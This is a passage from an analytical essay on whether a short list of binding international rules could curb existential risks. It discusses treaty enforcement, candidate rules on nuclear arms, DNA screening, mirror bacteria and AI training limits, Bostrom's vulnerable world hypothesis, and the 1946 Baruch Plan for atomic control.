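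A similar dispute concerns the Montreal Protocol. Some economists had argued that, because environmental treaties are voluntary, they only record what countries would have done anyway. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the protocol had a real effect.

The review found signs that treaties work less well the more states negotiate them, perhaps because negotiators water down the text until everybody can accept it. More recent events support its pessimism about large negotiations. Talks on the planned UN plastics treaty, which Hoffman named as one that would need enforcement, collapsed in August 2025 with no agreement on even the basics. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater see the collapse as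 part of a wider "institutional paralysis", in which environmental treaties produce many meetings and decisions but little real-world impact.

### A verdict on premise 2

States sometimes obey international rules without a power above them to enforce those rules, so the strong form of the sceptics' case is false. Countries destroyed their declared chemical weapons under inspection and stopped making CFCs, and the United States lifted its steel tariffs. In the CFC and steel cases, the other parties could impose costs through trade and had good reason to do so.

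Premise 2 is therefore probably true of a rule whose breach is easy to detect, if the other parties are willing and able to punish the offender. It is unproven for the most important case, a great power that secretly builds something dangerous because it fears for its survival. International law gives such a state no clear permission to endanger everyone, but the current weapons treaties would let it withdraw on three months' notice, and trade sanctions might not deter it. Longer notice periods and penalties that continue after withdrawal would help, but the powerful states would have to agree to them before they felt threatened. They are most likely to agree if they fear the catastrophe more than they fear one another and can see that their rivals are keeping the same rule.

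## Which rules a minimal set would contain

Premise 3 is that the activities that need binding rules are few and identifiable. The obvious test is to try to list them, but "minimal" can mean at least three things. A minimal set of rules might cover the fewest subjects, intrude least on the people and states under it, or bind the fewest parties.

These aims can conflict. A treaty that only abolished nuclear weapons would cover one subject, but inspectors would need access to almost any building in a country to be sure it had hidden none, because a bomb's plutonium core weighs a few kilograms and is no bigger than a grapefruit. If the treaty also covered the plants that enrich uranium and separate plutonium, inspectors could concentrate on a few dozen large sites around the world. The broader treaty would be far less intrusive, but it would need more parties, because Brazil, Germany, Japan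 and the Netherlands have enrichment plants though no nuclear weapons.

An agreement with fewer parties can need more rules. If only the United States and China limited AI development, developers could move to a third country, so the two governments might have to restrict chip exports, foreign investment and even researchers' travel.

Ord's "bare minimum" refers to the number of rules, but how intrusive they are may matter more to his overall argument. A single rule that lets an authority watch every home is more dangerous than ten rules about reactors and data centres.

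### Three tests for including a rule

One test for including a rule is whether a single state, company or small group could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. If so, one exception can defeat the rule, which is the best reason to bind everyone capable of causing the catastrophe. Another test is whether others could detect a breach in time to stop it. If they would discover it only when people start dying, the rule prevents little, however severe the penalty. A third test is what benefits people would give up by obeying, since large losses give governments a reason to refuse the rule or cheat.

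| Candidate rule | Could one actor cause the catastrophe? | Would others see a breach in time? | What would people give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on nuclear arsenals | Yes, a state with a large arsenal | Usually for missiles and fuel plants, less often for stored warheads | Some deterrence |
| Screening of all DNA synthesis | Possibly, with the right pathogen | Only if every supplier screens well | A little money, speed and privacy |
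| Ban on mirror bacteria | Possibly, a single laboratory | Probably, while the work takes years | Very little |
| Limits on advanced AI | Possibly, a single developer | Probably for large projects, not for small ones | Potentially a great deal |
| Crime of endangering humanity | Yes, in the cases that matter most | Only with the help of other rules | Little, if the definition is narrow |

The rule for nuclear weapons depends on which catastrophe it is meant to prevent. A ceiling of a few hundred warheads per country would leave states with a deterrent, since France and the United Kingdom have long relied on no more than that. It might also prevent extinction. But Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan with 250 warheads of 100 kilotons each could cause a famine that killed about two billion people. A ceiling low enough to rule out such a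 famine would threaten deterrence, and the nuclear powers would resist it much harder.

Screening DNA orders is cheap and puts the burden on suppliers instead of on every biologist, but it can miss dangerous orders. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. A binding rule would therefore have to set a standard for how well companies screen. It would also have to cover the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

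Mirror bacteria are probably the best candidate for an outright ban. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the mirror-image forms of both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural predators. They thought that making one was at least a decade away, and recommended against trying. A ban would sacrifice few benefits, because the most promising use of mirror molecules is in long-lasting drugs, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell.

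Advanced AI is the hardest of these cases. A single developer might lose control of a dangerous system, but the same kind of system could speed up medicine and science. A workable rule would have to separate the most dangerous AI development from the rest, and that boundary is unclear and changes over time.

### Endangering humanity as a crime

Ord suggests making it an international crime to deliberately or recklessly impose a risk of extinction. This rule would work differently because it would not name any technology. In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) had already developed the idea of such a crime, which she called "postericide". A person commits it through systematic intentional or reckless conduct that is fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity.

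According to McKinnon, humanity is near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is operating, meaning a process that could quickly deplete or wipe out the world's population. Billions of people could therefore be near extinction if something was about to kill them all, while a few thousand with a reliable way of reproducing might be safe. The crime is creating such a danger, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for the catastrophe.

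McKinnon illustrates the idea with two imaginary cases. In one, an American president who dismisses climate science leaves the Paris Agreement, China follows, and the world eventually warms by 7°C. In the other, a fossil fuel company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, then collapses in a financial crash, and temperatures rise sharply. McKinnon does not argue that either case meets every condition for the crime, but the president's case suggests how broadly the crime could apply. The Paris Agreement's own terms allow countries to leave, and one country's departure causes disaster only through the later choices of many others. A court that could try a leader for leaving would have a say in ordinary energy policy.

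Courts would also need to know how much danger is too much. McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, under which people should act even without a precise probability when the possible loss is massive, the costs of prevention are not excessive, and the mechanism is well understood and the conditions for it are building up. McKinnon leaves the costs aside. The condition about the mechanism is a problem because, as McKinnon observes, people understand the dangers of climate change and nuclear winter much better than those of AI or synthetic biology. Under this test, it would be easier to prosecute someone over emissions than over an AI system, even though AI is a much clearer case of a danger that one actor could create.

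Recklessness is nonetheless an important part of the definition. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a convention against "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, but very few people want that. A scientist who risks it to make a discovery, or a government official who risks it to stay ahead of a rival, is a more likely culprit and is also more likely to be deterred by the prospect of prison.

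The natural place for such a crime is the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Campaigners have been trying to add ecocide, meaning severe destruction of the environment. *200 Words to Save the Planet* (Mackintosh 2021) traces the idea to the 1970s and the Vietnam War, but Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed it to the court's members only in 2024. Even if the members adopt a new crime, the court cannot prosecute it when it is committed by nationals of a member state that has not accepted it, or on that state's territory. China, India, Russia and the United States have not joined the court. The Security Council can refer a situation in a non-member state to the court, but any permanent member can veto the referral.

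Postericide would therefore work best as a supplement to more specific rules. If a treaty set a limit on a dangerous activity, knowingly exceeding it could count as evidence of recklessness. Judges would then have a clear standard to apply, and scientists would know in advance what they could be imprisoned for.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

All of these rules concern dangers that people have already thought of. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers inventions that nobody has made yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

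According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation, a lower threshold than existential catastrophe, means the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

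The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's description of the present world order, and it has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a serious crime.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
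3. People and governments have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In the thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

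Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could close every physics department, but students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers and raid homes. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, society breaks up into factions that fight one another with nuclear weapons.

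### Which dangers a short list can handle

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and a short list of rules between states would deal well with only some of them.

| Type | Example | Source of the danger | What protection would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups | Policing of individuals in every state |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors with an incentive to do great harm | A short list of verified rules between states |
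| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many actors, each doing slight harm | Agreement between states and regulation within them |
| 0 | An experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | A mistake about a new technology | Review of new technologies before anyone uses them |

Type 2a is closest to the problem Ord wants to solve. During the Cold War, each superpower kept nuclear missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other was about to. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent AI in the same category, because a developer may launch an unsafe system to avoid losing to someone more reckless. He writes that with effective global governance, such problems become trivial to solve by prohibiting the destructive use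 and inspecting for it. A short list of rules could do this if the great powers accepted the inspections.

For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the world would warm by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Authorities would not need to stop each polluter in advance, because emissions take time to build up and a few violations would do little harm. The treaty could be short and cover few subjects, but it would still be intrusive, because states would have to regulate energy, transport and farming to comply with it.

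Type 0 dangers are hard to put on any list in advance. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right. In a true Type 0 case, everyone would wrongly agree to go ahead. Preventing it would require independent reviewers with the power to delay an experiment that nobody had yet listed as dangerous.

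Type 1 poses the greatest difficulty, and it depends on both how destructive a technology is and how easy it is to use. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but probably not if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If 8,000 people each made one independent attempt to release such a pathogen, the authorities would have to keep each attempt's chance of success below about 1 in 800,000 to hold the overall risk below 1%.

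Bostrom estimates that persuading half of these people to change their minds would lower the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10%, because with many of those technologies the remaining half would still be more than enough to devastate civilization.

He describes one possible form of near-perfect policing, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that it could help despots, and does not claim that it would be desirable overall. But if a single attack could kill billions, one state that refused to police its people effectively would endanger everyone.

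A short list of rules can still delay the need for such policing. A new biological technique may at first require rare equipment and expertise, and while it does, governments can check the staff of a few laboratories and limit sales by a few suppliers. Bostrom recommends starting with such partial measures, though he warns that their protection may be temporary.

### Objections to the hypothesis

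The writer Maxwell Tabarrok replies that dangerous technologies usually have technological antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could counter an engineered virus. Tabarrok therefore thinks faster and more widespread invention can make the world safer. If an antidote takes ten years of research after the danger appears, doubling the speed of research would cut the world's exposure to five years.

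This is a good reason to fund defences, but discovering an antidote is only part of the work. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. No Western regulator authorised a Covid vaccine until December, and most of the world waited longer. A vaccine has to reach billions of people to counter an attacker who may need to succeed only once. Bostrom's Type 1 also covers only technologies against which ordinary defences fail. Tabarrok's argument makes it less likely that such technologies exist, but it is little help if one does.

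Tabarrok also objects that a government with the power to reduce a risk will not necessarily use it that way. Governments already subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming because small groups benefit. Badly aimed rules can make matters worse. For instance, a ban on using lasers to enrich uranium would be more likely to stop law-abiding companies that make reactor fuel than a state that wanted a bomb. These objections are strong against a global surveillance state but weaker against a minimal set of rules. Tabarrok accepts that monitoring and agreements have restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies might bring some easy gains.

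The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and had seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extremes, which is sensible when the proposed remedy is watching everybody. A flat trend is less reassuring, though, because a black ball would be a break with the past that people might not foresee from records of earlier weapons.

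The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet where this would happen. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, so its inhabitants have never seen one. Its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide once it is hot enough, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not checked the details, but the example illustrates how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a very long time without suspecting it.

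Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but points out that nobody can test it in the usual way, since it concerns every technology people might ever invent. He also argues that how dangerous a technology is depends on its context. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fireproof materials, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity. This makes it harder to write a permanent list of forbidden technologies, and it means states should be able to remove a rule once defences have made it unnecessary.

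Nielsen suggests looking for an alternative to Bostrom's panopticon, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it could detect catastrophic threats while preserving people's freedoms. He expects much room for improvement because most surveillance so far has had little outside oversight. Bostrom mentions a similar safeguard, in which the system would work only with the permission of several independent parties. Both ideas deserve research, but neither is a finished design, and a guarantee would have to hold in every country for as long as the danger lasted.

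### Why the list cannot stay fixed

Even a good list would go out of date, and AI is the clearest example. Several draft agreements would limit the number of calculations, or operations, that a developer may use to train a model, because computing power is easier to measure than ability. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. To hold ability constant, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have to fall after three years to

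10²⁶ ÷ 6³ = 10²⁶ ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ operations.

If the limit stayed at 10²⁶ operations, developers could after three years build models that would have needed 216 times as much computing power with the original methods. Lowering the limit to 4.6 × 10²³ would offset this, but that is only about one and a half times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the lower limit would be much harder to police. With chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a month-long training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 96,000 chips, while one of 4.6 × 10²³ would take about 450.

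The right limit would also be uncertain. After three years, it should be 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations if efficiency grew threefold a year, but 10²³ if efficiency grew tenfold a year. Somebody would have to choose between limits that differ by a factor of 37, with billions of dollars and possibly human survival at stake.

According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, often far fewer. So a training limit of 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026 would not have stopped most of these models.

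In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored computers may soon be enough to build dangerous systems. Another user replied that the statement covered only "most" models, so Anthropic's most powerful ones may well have used more computing power. That is a fair correction, but if efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, the problem will arise only a year or two later.

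A different measure might last longer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. More efficient methods lower the loss, so the limit would not have to change each time someone invented one. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its loss stayed the same.

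Biological lists need updating too. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins to get many of them past the software that screens DNA orders. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. New subjects can also appear, such as mirror bacteria, which hardly featured in discussions of existential risk until the warning of December 2024. A treaty drafted in 2020 would probably have left them out.

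### Who may change the list

If every change needs the consent of every state, the list will lag behind the danger. The amendment that enlarged the Security Council in the 1960s took effect about 20 months after the General Assembly voted for it, which is quick for a change to the UN Charter. If AI training became six times more efficient each year, it would become about 20 times more efficient in that time. But if a small body can change the list on its own, states give it a power whose limits they do not know.

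Some treaties let a majority bind every member on some decisions but require each state's consent for others. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds even the members that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

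The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also has a list, which members can update, of chemicals that states must declare and inspectors must check. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, members agreed in 2019 to add that family of chemicals to the list, and the change took effect in June 2020. The general ban already covered Novichoks, so using them as weapons was illegal before they were listed.

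A minimal set for existential risk could borrow from both. A technical body could adjust numerical limits, such as one on training, within a range set by the treaty. A large majority of states could add items to an existing subject, such as a new pathogen to a screening list. Only a treaty amendment could add a new subject. The technical body might also be able to impose a temporary emergency ban that lapsed after, say, six months unless states ratified it. Bostrom warns that the time between discovering a danger and having to stop it could be as short as hours or days, which is too short for an ordinary vote.

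The power to amend becomes general lawmaking when a body can decide which subjects it governs and can bind states that object. A vague mandate could have this effect even if nobody intended it. The US Constitution, for example, lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat that Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had grown beyond his federal quota to use on his own farm. The court reasoned that if many farmers did the same, together they would affect the national wheat market.

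In the same way, a global authority with a mandate to prevent "anything that raises existential risk" could extend its rules to trade disputes, migration and what children learn about other countries, since all of these can affect the chance of a great-power war. The treaty would therefore have to list the subjects it covers, and an independent court would need the power to strike down rules on anything else. These limits would slow the authority's response to unforeseen dangers, but without them a minimal set of rules could grow into the general government that Ord wants to avoid.

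### Are the activities few and identifiable?

Premise 3 is mostly true of the dangers known today. The list might contain large nuclear arsenals and the materials for them, the making of dangerous pathogens, mirror life, and the most advanced AI development. The list is short, and governments can identify most of these activities through materials, equipment or suppliers that are still fairly scarce. AI is the least certain entry because the computing power needed for a given ability is falling quickly.

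The premise is false if it means that states could agree on the rules once and never change them. They would need a standing power to revise the numbers in the rules and a slower procedure for adding subjects. The premise would also be false if someone discovered a way to kill billions of people with materials found in any home, because enforcing even a single rule would then require policing everyone. Nobody knows whether such a discovery is possible. Until there is evidence of one, the possibility is a good reason to control scarce materials and build defences early, but a weak reason to build a worldwide surveillance system.

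## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority with great power over atomic energy and almost none over anything else. It would have controlled the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for atomic bombs. Albert Einstein and others wanted a full world government to prevent atomic war, but the American plan was the first detailed design for an authority limited to one danger. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the plan for lessons about AI.

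The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, turned to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. In about seven weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

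### Why inspection alone would not be enough

The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had started from, in which countries would promise not to build atomic bombs and let inspectors check. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of the same steps. For example, a reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what a government intended to do with the material, and a government could change its mind.

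Inspection also posed serious practical problems. A single plant for enriching uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and would struggle to look for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know. Finally, a government that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

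Later history partly contradicts this pessimism. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have run enrichment plants under international inspection for decades without building a bomb. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991. Inspection has worked best with governments that did not badly want the bomb.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out all the dangerous work itself. They counted an activity as dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and turning that material into a weapon. Only the Authority would therefore be allowed to mine uranium, enrich it, run reactors that made plutonium, or do research on atomic explosives.

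Governments, companies and universities could do the rest, with a licence where necessary. Doctors could use radioactive tracers, universities could run small research reactors, and countries could run some power stations on fuel leased from the Authority. Making that fuel would also have generated power, so about half of all atomic power would have come from the Authority's own plants.

This division depended on two technical claims. The first was that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which occurs in high concentrations only in special geological conditions. The consultants acknowledged that control would be much harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. The second was that the Authority could "denature" fuel by adding something that made it useless for bombs but still usable in power stations, and that removing the additive would take a large and conspicuous effort.

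Neither claim held up well. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, observes that uranium later turned up where nobody had expected it, and that after 25 years nobody had shown that denaturing worked. The consultants had expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and they wanted the Authority to do research partly so that it would know when to move the line. But moving it could have been very difficult. If denaturing had failed after countries had built power stations that relied on it, the Authority would have had to take over part of their electricity supply.

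### How a seized plant would give warning

Under the plan, only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, so any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owners said it was for. The consultants called such a violation a "red light". Other countries could respond years before a bomb existed, without having to prove that the owners wanted one.

The Authority's own plants were a harder problem, because each would stand on some country's territory and that country's army could seize it. The consultants thought that UN guards could be little more than a token. They relied instead on the fact that a seizure would be obvious and that making weapons afterwards would take time. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) estimates that a country would need a year or more to produce enough bombs to affect a war. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among the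 major powers, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others could seize theirs.

One participant illustrated this with a story, quoted by Wu, about the imaginary country of Ruritania. Its ruler sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and seize a plant, but still needs about a year to make a bomb. Meanwhile the other members go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft attack the plant first.

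A year's warning would have been a great improvement on a world where countries have finished bombs and an attack can come within minutes. But it would have helped only if other countries used the time. Those unwilling to fight could instead seize the plants on their own territory, and the arms race would then resume with several countries starting from equal positions.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on a say in the policy. He presented the resulting plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

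Baruch kept the Authority but weakened its claim to the mines. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, so he proposed only that uranium come under the Authority's "dominion", with arrangements that could vary from place to place. He also warned that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

Baruch's most important addition was punishment. He thought a country might need 12 months to make a bomb after seizing a plant, and much less if it had prepared in secret, so he wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. These included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under his proposal, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

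Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed fixed sanctions, apparently because they thought them unworkable. They accepted that their plan gave only a warning, but argued that no plan could give absolute security. Fixed sanctions were also a striking change in American policy. A year earlier, the United States had insisted on having a veto because it would not let other countries order its forces into action.

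Giving up the veto would in principle have exposed the United States to punishment too, but the Soviet Union had more to fear from a majority vote because it had far less support in the UN. An American memorandum also suggested that the treaty could define some early steps towards an atomic attack as an "armed attack", which would allow other countries to act in collective self-defence without the Council's approval. If countries had agreed to this, removing the veto would have mattered much less.

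### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June by proposing a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing ones within three months. One committee would then discuss how to share scientific information, and another how to ensure that countries complied. According to Wu, the Soviet Union recognised that an agreement on controls might never follow the ban.

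| Question | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls uranium mines? | The Authority, which also runs them | The Authority, by varying arrangements | National governments |
| Who runs plants that can make bomb material? | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violators? | Left open | The Security Council, without a veto | Each country under its own laws; any Council action subject to the veto |
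| When do American bombs go? | At a stage to be negotiated | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months, before controls |

On 30 December 1946, the UN commission approved a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947.

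The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 but had no power to put it into effect. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Why the plan failed

The veto clause attracted much of the attention at the time. Gromyko attacked it from the start and was still calling it a violation of the UN Charter on the day of the vote. But Baruch resigned soon afterwards, and the talks continued for almost three years without settling who should own the plants, how inspection should work or when the United States should give up its bombs. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, thought that Baruch's stance let the Soviet Union oppose the plan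 "for the wrong reason". The clause does seem to have made the plan easier to reject, but removing it would probably not have saved the plan.

Soviet secrecy was a more serious obstacle. In July 1946 Gromyko said the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty. The Authority's geologists and engineers would have travelled widely in the Soviet Union and might have learned where its important factories were, at a time when only the United States had atomic bombs.

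The Soviet position did soften. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, complained that his government appeared to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's cables, reports that on 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But the Soviet Union later offered only periodic visits to declared sites and very little to detect secret ones, which a country planning to cheat would have used.

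The order of the steps was probably the hardest problem. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept foreign control while the United States kept its bombs. The Soviet plan would have had the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The United States never set a date for destroying its bombs, and in 1947 the negotiators could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

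Even with the transition divided into stages, the Soviet Union would have taken a greater risk than the United States. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures of information might let a capable country build atomic weapons in four years instead of five, which was a real risk to the United States. But if the plan had collapsed, the United States would still have had its bombs and factories, while the Soviet Union would have had neither and would already have opened part of its territory to foreigners.

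The American monopoly made this imbalance worse. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that American troops were leaving the services rapidly and that Washington relied on the bomb to offset the large Soviet army. The monopoly also gave the Soviet Union a reason to delay agreement until it had its own bomb. In September 1944, before the bomb was built, the scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected the United States and Britain to stay ahead for four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The first Soviet test came almost five years after they made this prediction.

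Some writers suspect that the plan was never sincere. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) asserts that the plan's drafters "quietly intended" it to fail so that the United States and the Soviet Union could continue their atomic projects. Some American actions fit this view. The United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch's speech, and Congress passed a law that summer forbidding the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied with international safeguards. But a government that wanted an agreement and doubted it would get one might have done the same.

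The charge is especially hard to apply to the consultants, who had opposed the sanctions that made the plan more objectionable to Moscow and accepted that the United States would eventually lose its atomic monopoly. Baruch had wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons until the Secretary of State told him to keep to atomic energy, which sounds more like excessive ambition than a plot.

Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his terms. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a bomb of his own, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons. Gromyko's recollection is not proof, but it fits what both governments did. A better timetable and a softer line on the veto might have prolonged the negotiations, but they would probably not have changed either leader's mind.

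### Lessons for other narrow authorities

The 1946 plan came close to satisfying premise 3, because it covered a short list of activities that were mostly easy to identify. Yet it required foreign ownership of major industries, free movement for inspectors and a willingness to go to war with a violator. An authority limited to one subject can therefore still place large demands on national sovereignty. The commission's vote is weak evidence that countries would have accepted these demands, because no national legislature voted on the plan and nine of the ten countries that supported it had no bombs to give up.

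Agreement might be easier before anyone has a dangerous technology. A ban on mirror bacteria, for instance, would not require any country to destroy an arsenal or trust a rival to destroy one. But the danger would also seem more speculative, which could make governments less willing to accept inspections.

We can't tell from a single case which obstacle mattered most, because the monopoly, the secrecy and the dispute over the veto were all present at once. We also can't tell whether the Authority would have worked, since nobody built it. Nor does the plan's failure prove that great powers will always refuse intrusive controls. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States let each other's inspectors into missile bases and destroyed almost 2,700 missiles between them. By then each had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither depended on the other's honesty for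 its survival.

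## International control of advanced AI

Like atomic bombs in 1946, the largest AI models depend on a physical input that could help with international control. Bombs needed uranium, and these models need specialised chips that only a few companies can make. But private companies do most of the work on AI, and the chips are already in data centres around the world, which makes control harder.

Governments could ban the most dangerous AI development, create an agency to inspect or certify it, carry it out in a joint project, or agree on principles and leave the details to each country. The table compares an example of each approach.

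| Approach | Who is bound? | What is forbidden or shared? | How is it checked? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Member states, led by the US and China | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence are forbidden | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews, intelligence | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Certification agency | States that want to trade in AI | Development below agreed safety standards is forbidden | Audits of national regulators | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
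| Joint project | Members, and outsiders that want the benefits | Rival projects are forbidden; profits and access are shared | Oversight of large training runs | Exclusion from AI-related trade |
| Agreed principles | Governments, by political promise | Broad limits, such as human control | Reports and outside experts | Usually only criticism |

### A treaty against superintelligence

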